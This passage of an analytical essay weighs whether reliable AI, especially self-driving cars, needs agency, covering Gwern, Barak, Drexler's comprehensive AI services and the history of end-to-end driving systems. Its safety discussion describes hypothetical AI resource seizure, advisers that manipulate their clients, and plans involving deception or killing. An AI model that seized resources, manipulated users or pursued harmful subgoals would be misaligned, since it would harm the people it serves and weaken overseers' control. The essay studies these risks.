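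Karnofsky later became less confident in tools. His 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy, gives two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its conclusions. He also came to think his argument was less important after noticing that AI researchers were not making it. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. His reasons concern only how difficult tools would be to build, which is a weaker objection than saying they are impossible.

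### Gwern's economic claim

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the longest case against tools, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools in the market because they are better at acting and also become more intelligent. The essay gives much less support to the separate claim that nothing can be reliable without agency, though readers sometimes take it to show this.

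The economic claim starts from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time. If a person's approval accounts for half the time a trading system takes per decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed. The incentive to remove the person also grows as the software improves. If approval and calculation each take two seconds, removing the person makes the system twice as fast. If better software cuts the calculation to two milliseconds, removing the person makes the system about 1,000 times as fast.

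The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the software suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People who only supervise also lose the skill they would need to correct the machine.

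Finally, Gwern argues that customers want results rather than advice. They would rather be driven to their destination than get excellent directions. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, but expects the pressure for it to persist.

All of this supports the market prediction, but only the chess example bears on reliability. It shows that requiring human approval can make a capable system worse, not that the system needs wider goals, since a chess program that plays without help still only plays chess. The same is true of driving. Nobody would buy a robotaxi that waited for approval before braking, but a car that brakes without approval still doesn't need to plan beyond the trip.

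### Gwern's learning claim

In the second half of the essay, Gwern argues that a system learns and reasons better when it can choose what to do at every stage. It can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design its own network, and which experiments to run. He counts all of these choices as actions and cites research in which each improved performance.

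Choosing which data to collect, known as *active learning*, can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose engineers want to find a car's shortest stopping distance from a certain speed on a wet road. They know it is between 0 and 100 metres, and each test shows only whether the car stopped within a chosen distance. If they pick *n* distances at random, the gap between the longest failure and the shortest success averages about 200/*n* metres, so narrowing it to 10 centimetres takes about 2,000 tests. If they always test the midpoint of the remaining range, each result halves the range, and ten tests are enough, because 100/2^10 metres is just under 10 centimetres. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε with random choices, but only as log(1/ε) with the best choices. Noisy results and more complicated questions can shrink this advantage.

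The midpoint rule selects each test for what it will reveal, so it has a little of the agency that Gwern describes. But engineers can apply the rule themselves and put only the resulting number into the car. The benefit comes from choosing the data well, regardless of who chooses it, and the finished product doesn't need to keep choosing data.

Gwern's other examples stretch the word "action" further to include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input. By that standard, the specialised translation networks built on the transformer were agentic, even though they pursued no goals in the world. The success of attention is therefore no evidence that a reliable system must pursue such goals.

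Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match a tool where actions are useless and do better where they help. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Even then, the proof compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and both might be good enough for a job that allows no more than one serious failure in 20 million miles. The proof also leaves out safety, although an agent that can take more actions can take more harmful ones.

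The passage most relevant to reliability is about systems trained on records of human behaviour. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the records contain few examples of how to recover from them. Go programs trained only on human games could mishandle a "ladder", a chain of forced moves that good players seldom play out when it is losing. A mistake can put such a program in an unfamiliar position, where its next move may be bad too, and the errors accumulate. Suppose a car trained to imitate human drivers makes 1,000 decisions per trip and errs once in 100,000 decisions. It averages 0.01 bad decisions per trip if it recovers at once, but about 5 if every decision after the first mistake is also bad. Doubling the length of the trip doubles the first figure but roughly quadruples the second.

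This is a serious problem for reliability in an open environment, and it supports the first step of the five-step argument. Gwern's solution is to let the system explore, so that it reaches bad situations during training and learns to recover from them. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that had never occurred in human games.

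Engineers can do some of this exploring for a driving system by simulating skids and near misses and training it on the right responses. They will miss some situations, and a system that explores for itself may find more of them. That advantage could be large if the long tail contains a million kinds of event. But a system that explores during training does not need broad goals when it is used. AlphaGo's training was highly agentic in Gwern's sense, and it produced a program that chose Go moves. Go is a closed environment, so this example does not show that the same would hold on a street.

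### Barak's forklift

Language models provided a new test of the argument because they acquired broad abilities mainly by predicting text. The computer scientist Boaz Barak compared them to forklifts in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A forklift lets its driver lift more than a much stronger person could, but the driver decides what to lift. In the same way, a model trained to continue text could supply intelligence to a person or an AI agent without having goals of its own.

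When readers pointed him to Gwern's essay, Barak answered that he did not doubt the usefulness of agents or claim that people must approve every action. He argued that an agent's capability comes mainly from training on prediction. Developers can train a predictor on existing text through trillions of small updates, which would be impractical if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that 99.9 percent of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5 went into prediction, and that a light "adapter" then turned the predictor into a chatbot. A stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would, in his view, have the same structure.

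One critic agreed that intelligence and agency are logically separate but thought that they develop together in practice. The critic argued that training a network on many difficult tasks produces both, while training it on prediction produces mostly intelligence. But the resulting predictor is very easy to convert into an agent, and competition encourages developers to do so. Barak accepted that such conversions happen. The critic still thought that Barak was probably overestimating either the truth or the interest of his claim about the source of the intelligence, and Barak replied that the critic was underestimating one or the other.

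Barak's estimate is out of date because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, as Gwern would have expected. A share of computation is also a poor guide to a system's behaviour, since a small adapter can determine what the system tries to do. Barak did establish that a system can gain very broad competence from a method that doesn't reward outcomes in the world. Gwern acknowledges, however, that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents by predicting what people write. Such a predictor can therefore behave like an agent when prompted to.

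Barak also applied his view to driving. He expected a self-driving car to get from New York to Los Angeles by dividing the trip into many short ones, each with measurable progress, rather than by being trained with a reward only for reaching Los Angeles. If he is right, a car can complete a long task with short-range goals, which supports the usual objection to the fifth step.

### From predictors to products

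AI companies did turn their predictors into products that act. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand and investor enthusiasm. It quotes a January 2025 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft and Google also promoted agents at their 2025 conferences.

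In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for the user, and that July it added an agent mode to ChatGPT. By late 2026, consumer agents from OpenAI and Meta were widely used.

Gwern's market prediction has therefore done well. Karnofsky was right that very capable systems could run as tools, since chatbots that only answer questions came first and remain useful, but he was wrong to expect that form to remain the default. Neither result settles whether reliability requires agency. Companies gave these products the power to act because customers wanted them to send emails and make purchases, not just give advice. To test whether it does, researchers would need to compare systems that do the same job with equally little supervision but differ in how far ahead they plan and how many ways of doing it they consider.

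Commercial pressure can also widen a system's goals beyond what its task requires. Gwern describes how YouTube first used software that predicted which video a user would watch next, then replaced it with a reinforcement learning system that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called it the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could lead users "toward a different state". A robotaxi company could likewise train its software to maximise repeat bookings or revenue across the fleet, although neither is necessary for driving safely. Eric Drexler, whose comprehensive AI services model is the main alternative to this picture, nevertheless expected narrower systems to win commercially.

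## Comprehensive AI services: Drexler's alternative from 2019

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed his alternative at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His colleague, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and people who worried about advanced AI mostly imagined a single agent that pursues goals and improves itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead describes a growing collection of services. Each service does a limited job, and together they could eventually do any job people want done.

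Unlike Karnofsky's tools, these services may act without a person's approval. Drexler limited each service's job rather than its power to act, so his proposal can apply to a self-driving car in traffic.

### Bounded services

A service, in Drexler's sense, delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation program takes in a text, returns its translation and stops. A robotaxi trip also fits the definition. The result is arrival at one address, the resources are one car and its computers, and the job ends when the passenger gets out.

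Drexler argued that these bounds remove the motive for dangerous behaviour. He recalled a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that even the goal of playing the best possible chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. But a program that has two minutes to choose a move, on the computer it already has, gains nothing from doing so, however intelligent it is. If this is right, the fifth step of the five-step argument fails for bounded tasks, because a system can pursue a goal without posing much alignment risk.

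The argument is weaker when the bounds are loose. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), called Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions. In the discussion that followed, Ngo asked what a service would do if it found a way to seize extra resources before its time ran out. A commenter answered that it would seize them, and that the hope was for no such opportunity to exist within the time limit. That hope is reasonable for a car choosing its path for the next few seconds, but less so for a service that has a year to reduce traffic deaths in a city.

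Drexler also expected that pressure to improve services would keep them narrow. A vehicle designed for one job lacks what other jobs need, so a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, developers who train a system to do one task well and efficiently would leave it little capacity for anything else. He noted that this requires training that penalises wasted resources and unwanted side effects.

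Drexler thought that a service with a task as narrow as translation could still benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, which it would use only to translate. He expected broad knowledge to be valuable for driving too, and harmless in itself. He imagined a car that uses superhuman intelligence to predict whether people would approve of the outcome of each manoeuvre, but only drives to the address the passenger chose. He could therefore accept the second step, that reliability requires a world model wider than the task, and still reject the fourth, that using such a model well requires pursuing goals.

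### Generality in the collection

In Drexler's proposal, no single service has to be general, because the whole collection and the process that extends it are general together. He pictured the possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that each cover part of it. If no tile covers a request, a development service trains a new system, which is slower and uses more resources. If that fails, an even slower process researches new methods. To find the right tile, software could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers in which similar items lie close together, much as online shops match customers to products.

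This picture depends on separating competence from learning. Drexler asked readers to imagine a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories. The scientist might still solve hard problems, and we would still call them intelligent. Software developers routinely make this separation when they train a system and then release copies that no longer change.

Drexler treated agents as one product among others. He counted self-driving cars as agents and expected people to want many other systems that plan and act. He denied only that developing such systems requires a general, self-modifying agent. AI research consists of tasks such as designing chips, building benchmarks and testing products, and none of them requires competence at everything. If AI services gradually took over these tasks, AI could improve very quickly without any one system rewriting itself.

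### How a fleet handles something new

Drexler used self-driving cars to show how this kind of learning works. A central process combines the cars' experience, trains better software and sends it back to all of them, rather than each car learning on its own. His example was Tesla, which was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware.

Suppose a city starts to close streets with a thin chain between two posts, and a fleet has never encountered one. The first car to arrive detects the posts but not the chain, and drives into it. The car reports the impact, and a service at the company flags the report. Another service searches the fleet's recordings and finds 30 similar scenes, mostly from car parks, and a simulator adds several thousand variations. The developers train a new version on these examples. They check that it stops for chains and hasn't started to stop for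 overhead cables. Two weeks after the collision, every car receives the new version.

The car that hit the chain learned nothing. If it had come to another chain an hour later, it would have hit that one too, unless staff had told the fleet to avoid the area. The organisation learned from the collision, and cars in other cities can now handle chains they have never encountered. Waymo's training cycle follows the same general pattern.

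According to Drexler, if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, a particular car in a fleet of *N* cars has at most a 1/*N* chance of encountering a given error. Only one car has to make the mistake before developers can correct it for the whole fleet.

This assumes that the correction arrives before the event happens again. The fleet in the earlier example drives two million miles a week and meets each of 1,000 kinds of rare event once in 10 million miles. If a correction takes two weeks, the fleet drives another four million miles on the old software, and each kind of event causes 0.4 further failures on average. If the old software fails at every kind, the fleet has about 1,400 failures in total and then no more. A fleet ten times as large would have about 5,000, though fewer per car, because more cars would be driving on the old software during each delay.

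The process achieves much less in the earlier case of a million kinds of event, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. There, 200 million miles of corrections lower the failure rate by only 2 percent. Now suppose the million kinds fall into 20,000 families of 50, and correcting one member of a family corrects them all. The fleet meets each family once in 200 million miles on average, so over that distance it meets and corrects about 63 percent of the families. The value of a separate development process therefore depends heavily on how widely its corrections generalise, which may depend on how much knowledge of the world the system already has.

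The old software still has to handle the first encounter. Drexler acknowledged that filling a gap between tiles has "first-use costs", and mentioned data and computing power. Someone who needs a translation from an unsupported language can wait for a new service, but a car in traffic has to act immediately, so the first-use costs can include a collision.

Drexler suggested two ways to reduce this burden. A system could ask a person for advice when it expects people to be concerned about an action but is unsure whether they would approve. The whole fleet could also learn from each answer, so that people do not have to answer the same question for every car. Asking helps only if the car recognises the problem early enough to slow down or stop.

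He also recommended components that learn about the world beyond the task. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a system that has learned only from roads may predict them badly. This is a substantial concession to the second step of the five-step argument, because the car's reliability depends on knowledge from outside driving. But using that knowledge does not require the car to have any wider goal.

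### Whether one integrated system would do better

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed that services would come before general agents, because structured systems are usually available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single integrated agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one. He cited computer vision and language processing, where networks trained *end to end*, from raw input to final output, had overtaken systems assembled from separate parts, and robotics, where the same seemed to be happening.

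Drexler considered end-to-end training compatible with his model, since developers can use such training to build a single service, such as Google's neural translation system. He doubted that one training process could cover every task. He found it unclear what the inputs, outputs and measure of success would be for a system that had to learn witty conversation and skilful driving together. He expected broad competence to come from combining specialised services, much as a company combines the skills of chemists and accountants.

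Ngo also thought that services would become superhuman in many ways before any single general system did, but he argued that Drexler underestimated how far they would converge on something like one goal-directed agent. In his view, more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. In a self-driving car, a component that only measures the distance to the vehicle ahead is easy to test, but a car built entirely from such components may fail to interpret a police officer's instructions. A component that interprets the whole scene could do better, but testing it may be almost as hard as testing the car.

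Shah's evidence is about performance rather than goals. A network trained end to end to drive could outperform a car built from separate parts while planning only a few seconds ahead. That would make it a more integrated service, but not a general agent.

### When a collection behaves as an agent

In the comments on Shah's summary, the AI safety writer Wei Dai asked why people wouldn't build a general agent out of services, or use services to design one, as soon as they could. Drexler had accepted that this was possible. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and called for research into unintended agent-like behaviour. But he did not expect it to be the normal result, because services that compete with or criticise each other need not share a goal, and a fixed program cannot negotiate with other services or adapt its behaviour to theirs.

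A fixed program can still be part of an agent. A service could receive a goal, some notes and an image of a computer screen, and return one action and a new set of notes, taking ten seconds per call. A very simple program could carry out the action, return the notes to the service and call it again. Although each call is bounded, the system as a whole has no such limit and could pursue the goal for months. Shah raised a related concern about systems with external memory, which can plan while in use even if their training has ended. A driving system also runs in a loop, but only until the end of the trip.

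Dai also asked why a bounded planning service would avoid harmful plans. If someone asks for a plan to cure cancer, the service might finish on time and return a plan that involves deceiving or killing people. Armstrong had made much the same objection to tool AI. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan rather than to the service. He felt this would make them easier to deal with, but admitted he couldn't really explain why.

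Drexler proposed a solution to one version of the problem, in which an adviser manipulates its client. Suppose the adviser's score is the expected result of giving the advice. If a plan is worth 10 points and the client has a 50 percent chance of accepting it, it scores 5. A plan worth 7 points with a 90 percent chance scores 6.3, so the adviser recommends the worse plan. The adviser also benefits from any wording that makes the client more likely to agree. Drexler suggested scoring each plan by its expected result *if the client follows it*. The plans then score 10 and 7, and the adviser can't raise its score by persuading the client.

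This addresses part of Yudkowsky's worry that a tool would choose its words for their effect on the user. It does not protect against harms that the scoring of a plan misses, and Drexler expected competition to favour manipulative advisers in many cases anyway.

### What the development process needs to know

Separating development from use may only move the need for general intelligence into development. In the chain example, someone had to work out that the chain was a barrier, what a good driver would do about it, and which other objects the correction might affect. The car did not need most of that knowledge because the company's engineers had it. AI services that replaced the engineers would need it, and might also have to plan over the weeks it takes to prepare a release.

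Drexler argued that development also consists of bounded tasks. Designing a system for a given purpose, with given machines and a short deadline, does not require open-ended action in the world. He thought basic AI research could proceed quickly with little human involvement. But people would still set the objectives and judge the results when developing applications, because that is part of making a product useful.

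Dai doubted that narrow services could do all of this work. His example was a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little data to train it on, and the past may be a poor guide. A general-purpose reasoner might manage, but it could also replace many of the narrow services, and Drexler's picture would then no longer describe the world. Dai worried that the services most important for safety would be among the hardest to build and so might arrive after the dangerous ones. Shah suggested that services could handle complex questions by splitting them into simpler ones, but had no detailed account of how.

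For a robotaxi company, this means much of the alignment risk could lie in the development process rather than in the cars. That helps with oversight, because people can delay a software release to review it but cannot delay a decision to brake. But an error in the development process can reach every car at once.

People could misuse even a safe collection of services. Drexler gave the example of a reinforcement learning system with internet access, told to maximise the money in certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid to cause one. In his 2019 *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander thought that services could be safer and easier to control than general agents, but he was also still concerned about misuse. Dai thought Drexler focused too narrowly on what people choose to do with AI, because AI could also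 change the world faster than well-meaning people can adjust their judgement.

### Drexler's update after language models

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. Four years later, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He concluded that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

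He made two larger concessions. He now thought language models significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that putting every ability into one system would make it needlessly complicated. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them. Like Gwern, he noted that a language model can imitate an agent, and he added that the result could be dangerous.

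Drexler was somewhat reassured that these models acquire broad knowledge from text without having to act in the world. This seemed to reduce the need for extensive reinforcement learning in human-like environments, which he considered riskier. It is less reassuring now that developers use far more reinforcement learning.

He also concluded that general capabilities make specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many roles through further training or instructions. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and eventually do the work of a general agent while remaining easier to monitor and correct. One reader objected that this might suit the productive economy but not an individual who wants a machine to make money by any available means without supervision, for whom a general agent would be very valuable.

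### The picture and the products

The essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS) for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The essay's author got the impression from the report that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, but acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this.

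The report gives good grounds for that impression. Drexler found it "difficult to imagine" what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. He also wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. General language models can now translate and plan a route. Drexler observed that a company can spread the cost of training over many copies of a system. With a general model it can also spread the cost over many tasks, which helps to explain why these models kept their other abilities.

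The report contained some signs of this development. Drexler described a Google network that translated between 12 pairs of languages nearly as well as networks built for a single pair, with no more parameters than one of them. He interpreted its internal representations as capturing meaning largely independently of any particular language. He treated this as evidence that a translator could use broad knowledge, but did not predict that one model would do many unrelated jobs.

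His account fits much better with how companies use general models. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, and developers train and test a new version before releasing it. Each call takes in and returns a limited amount of text, then ends. A coding product may use one call to choose the relevant files, another to propose a change, and a third to review the result after ordinary software has run the tests. Waymo's Gemini-trained model, which only supplies hints, is also a bounded service.

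Language models have also made learning and use harder to separate, because they can pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples within a single call, without any change to their parameters. A car with such a model might misread an officer's unusual gesture once and interpret it correctly a minute later. Waiting for a new release would then be less of a problem, but the car's behaviour would be harder to test in advance because it would depend on what the car had just seen.

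Agents such as OpenAI's Operator depart further from Drexler's picture. They combine many bounded calls into a longer task, like the service that passes notes from one call to the next. The time limit on each call therefore does little to limit how long the whole system pursues a goal. That depends on the user's request and on when the surrounding software stops the loop.

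## How driving systems moved from modules to large learned models, 1989 to 2026

Drexler and Shah disagreed about whether one integrated network would outperform a set of specialised parts. Engineers have been trying both designs on roads since the 1980s. A *modular driving system* has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, connected by interfaces that engineers define. An *end-to-end driving system* is a network that developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving path or steering and braking commands. The two designs failed in different ways, and the large models of 2026 combine features of both.

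### ALVINN and the DARPA cars

ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989, was an end-to-end system. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes its input as a video image of 30 by 32 pixels and an even coarser laser image of distances. A middle layer of 29 units connected these to 45 outputs, each representing a different sharpness of turn. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images. After half an hour of training, it could follow a road about as well as the image-processing programs his colleagues had spent many months developing. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny weather, at half a metre per second.

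A year later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that the network could learn to control the van in under five minutes by watching a person drive. But the original ALVINN could only follow a road and couldn't choose between roads. At a fork it might favour both branches, making the steering swing back and forth between them. It also couldn't stop for an obstacle or plan a path around one.

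Modular cars won two of the three races for driverless vehicles that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Stanford University's Stanley won the 2005 race across the Mojave Desert, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in 2007 on a closed course with junctions and other traffic. In *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of slides from Waymo, Vanhoucke divides a modular car's work into four tasks: working out where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next, and what the car should do. A separate part of the software handles each task and passes its result to the next.

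Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo write in *EMMA* (2024) that the main advantage of this design is that engineers can debug and improve each part separately. Its weakness is the interfaces between parts, because engineers decide in advance what information each part passes to the next, with particular situations in mind, and a new situation may not fit. Suppose the perception part describes everything near the car as a box with a position, a speed and a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". The planner then receives the label "pedestrian" for both a police officer directing traffic and a man waiting for a bus, however good the cameras are. Engineers can add an "officer" label, and later a field for gestures, but they also have to rewrite the parts that use them. Waymo started with many specialised models of this kind and now calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at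 scale.

### From camera to steering

DARPA also funded an end-to-end project called DAVE, in which a radio-controlled model car learned from recordings of a person's steering to drive through a junk-filled alley. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) report in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that it crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings. Their team at NVIDIA tried the idea again on full-size cars, training a network with about 250,000 parameters on lane-keeping examples from about 72 hours of driving. The network took in the image from one front camera and returned a single steering value, the inverse of the turning radius.

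On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another. In its simulator, the team counted each human intervention as six seconds. If each intervention on the road is also counted as six seconds, 98 percent means one intervention every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of divided highway without an intervention.

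The network's early layers responded to the edges of the road, although nobody had labelled them in the training images. Training the network only to steer had therefore given it some representation of its surroundings. This representation was far from a world model, because the network didn't predict how the scene would change. The network also had no route input, so a passenger could not have told it to turn left at the next junction. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, lists questions the project raised, including whether an end-to-end approach could scale to production.

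### Why copying people is not enough

Records of experts contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake, as Gwern noted of Go and Pomerleau had earlier warned of driving in his paper on ALVINN. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed how much this lack of examples can increase the errors of a system trained on such records.

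Suppose a system makes *T* decisions on a trip, and each bad decision adds a penalty of at most 1. Let ε be the probability that it departs from what an expert driver would do, measured in situations the expert gets into. The system's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε, because there are *T* chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and a mistake can lead to up to *T* bad decisions. Many systems do better than this upper limit, but Ross and colleagues cite cases in which the penalty does grow with the square of *T*.

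In the earlier example, an imitating car makes 1,000 decisions per trip and errs once in 100,000. The theorem's limit is 1,000² × 0.00001, or 10 bad decisions per trip. A car that never recovers averages about 5, half the limit, because when it errs, its first mistake comes about halfway through the trip on average.

Now suppose the car has learned to return to its lane within 20 decisions, and still errs only once in 100,000 decisions when recovering from its own mistakes. The expected number of bad decisions falls to 0.01 × 20, or 0.2, and doubling the trip only doubles it. In general, the expected number of extra bad decisions is at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If *u* stays small on long trips, this limit grows in proportion to the trip's length, *T*, rather than to its square.

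Ross and colleagues proposed a way of collecting the data for this, which they called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the system on the expert's own driving.
2. Let the system drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train again on everything, and repeat from the second step.

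They tested it on steering a car in a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.* On a public road, the second step would mean letting a half-trained car make mistakes among other people, so developers have often created examples of mistakes artificially instead. NVIDIA's team mounted cameras to the left and right of the main one to show roughly what it would see if the car had drifted. They labelled these images with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

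Corrective data can't help after a mistake from which no expert could recover, such as driving off a bridge. In that case *u* can be as large as the rest of the trip, and the total error may again grow with the square of *T*. The method also needs an expert who knows what to do in each situation the system reaches. It deals well with drifting out of a lane, but it produces examples of a chain across the street or an officer's unusual gesture only if the system happens to encounter them.

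### ChauffeurNet and its 60 days of driving

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tested at Waymo whether enough data would make these corrections unnecessary. They used about 30 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving. They kept a modular perception system, which drew a top-down map of the scene with other road users as boxes. The ChauffeurNet model turned this map into a path, and a conventional controller turned the path into steering and acceleration.

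The version that only imitated human drivers handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes in simulation. When a parked car blocked part of the road, this version hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In 20 trials that began with its own car off-centre on the approach to a curve, it never recovered.

Bansal and colleagues then shifted the car in some training examples by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. Some of these paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, so the team added penalties for both. For a random share of the examples, they turned off imitation and trained the model on the penalties alone. The model recovered in all 20 trials. In the parked-car trials, some of which started the car too fast to avoid a collision, it hit the parked car 10 percent of the time.

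The experiments also revealed a misleading shortcut. The network received the car's recent movements as an input, and in recordings of human drivers, a car about to stop at a stop sign is usually already slowing down. A network can therefore learn to stop only when the car is already slowing, and when it drives by itself, it never starts to slow and so never stops. The team hid the past movements from the network in half of the training examples, so that it had to rely on other cues. This is a small example of the difference between a predictive and a causal model, since slowing down predicts a stop very well in the recordings, but the sign causes the stop.

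In tests on recordings, the pure imitator predicted paths closer to the human driver's than the final model did, although it drove far worse. In such *open-loop* tests, the model's output doesn't move the car, so its errors can't accumulate. A *closed-loop* test carries out each decision, which then affects the model's next input.

ChauffeurNet drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning. It couldn't make U-turns, and in rare situations it was sometimes too aggressive, for example when it tried to pass a slow vehicle. They expected further progress to come from exploring difficult situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

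### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla went further and moved its driving decisions into learned networks. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in early 2024, replaced about 300,000 lines of control code, according to the personal site *Tesla FSD Production Deployment* (kvynlim, 2026). Before the change, Klender of the news site Teslarati wrote that such a network would be less predictable and its problems harder to diagnose.

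Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), described the company's current design in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk at a computer vision conference that June. One large network receives camera video, navigation data, the car's own motion and sound. As a rough illustration, he said that 30 seconds of this input amounts to two billion tokens, the units of data that a network processes, which the network must reduce to two tokens, one for the next steering and one for the next acceleration. It must find the right causes in the input, so that the car doesn't brake because tree branches are moving. ChauffeurNet also had to find the right causes, but in a much smaller input.

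The network also outputs vehicle positions, traffic light states, a 3D reconstruction and descriptions in ordinary language, none of which control the car. Engineers use these outputs to find out why the car acted badly. For testing, Tesla trains a second network on the same data to generate the next scene from the recent scene and an action, which makes it a world model in this report's sense. After a car passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, for example, engineers could replay the scene with newer software to see whether the car kept more distance.

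The whole driving network runs on Tesla's own computer in the car. Most owners still have to supervise it, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page states that the feature does not make the car autonomous. By June 2026 the company also ran robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas with no one supervising from inside the car.

Wayve, a British company that Alex Kendall started in 2017, sells driving software to other carmakers, which gives it a commercial reason to want generality. Kendall told the investment firm Sequoia Capital, in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, that Wayve needed "one large intelligence" that it could adapt quickly, because a separate network for each customer's application would overload the company. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that Wayve trains its models on tens of petabytes of data, partly from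 its own drivers and partly from supermarket and courier delivery vans. Slides by Wayve's Simone Fabris advertise driving in 90 major cities in three months without high-definition maps, which record lanes and signs in detail before a car arrives.

### EMMA: a general model as the driver

Earlier networks learned mainly from driving. Waymo built EMMA on Gemini, a model already trained on text and images about almost every subject. Hwang and colleagues gave it camera video, a route instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and trained it to write the car's next positions as text. With other prompts, the same model located objects, traced lanes or reported whether the road was temporarily blocked. Training it on paths, objects and lanes together improved its performance on all three. Hwang and colleagues call EMMA a "generalist" only in the sense that it does many driving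 tasks.

Training EMMA to explain its driving decisions improved its planning. Each explanation described the scene, the locations of important road users and what they were doing, then gave one of 12 broad driving decisions, such as keeping the car's low speed. EMMA planned about as well when it wrote the path before the explanation, so the benefit seems to come largely from learning to explain, and less from reasoning through a scene before acting. If so, a general model's reasoning might improve a driving system during training without delaying it on the road.

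EMMA achieved the best results at the time on one public planning benchmark and competitive results on another. Both benchmarks are open-loop tests, which compare predicted paths with recorded ones, and ChauffeurNet's results had raised doubts about such tests. Hwang and colleagues named several obstacles to using EMMA in a car. It could not combine camera images with radar or with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and this limited its perception of 3D space. It needed more computing power than conventional models, and testing it in a closed loop would require realistic, computationally demanding simulation of the sensors.

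### Waymo's present design

Waymo kept the general model but did not use it to steer the car. Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* introduced the Waymo Foundation Model as a combination of driving-specific learning and the world knowledge of general models. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* later described the foundation model's three main parts.

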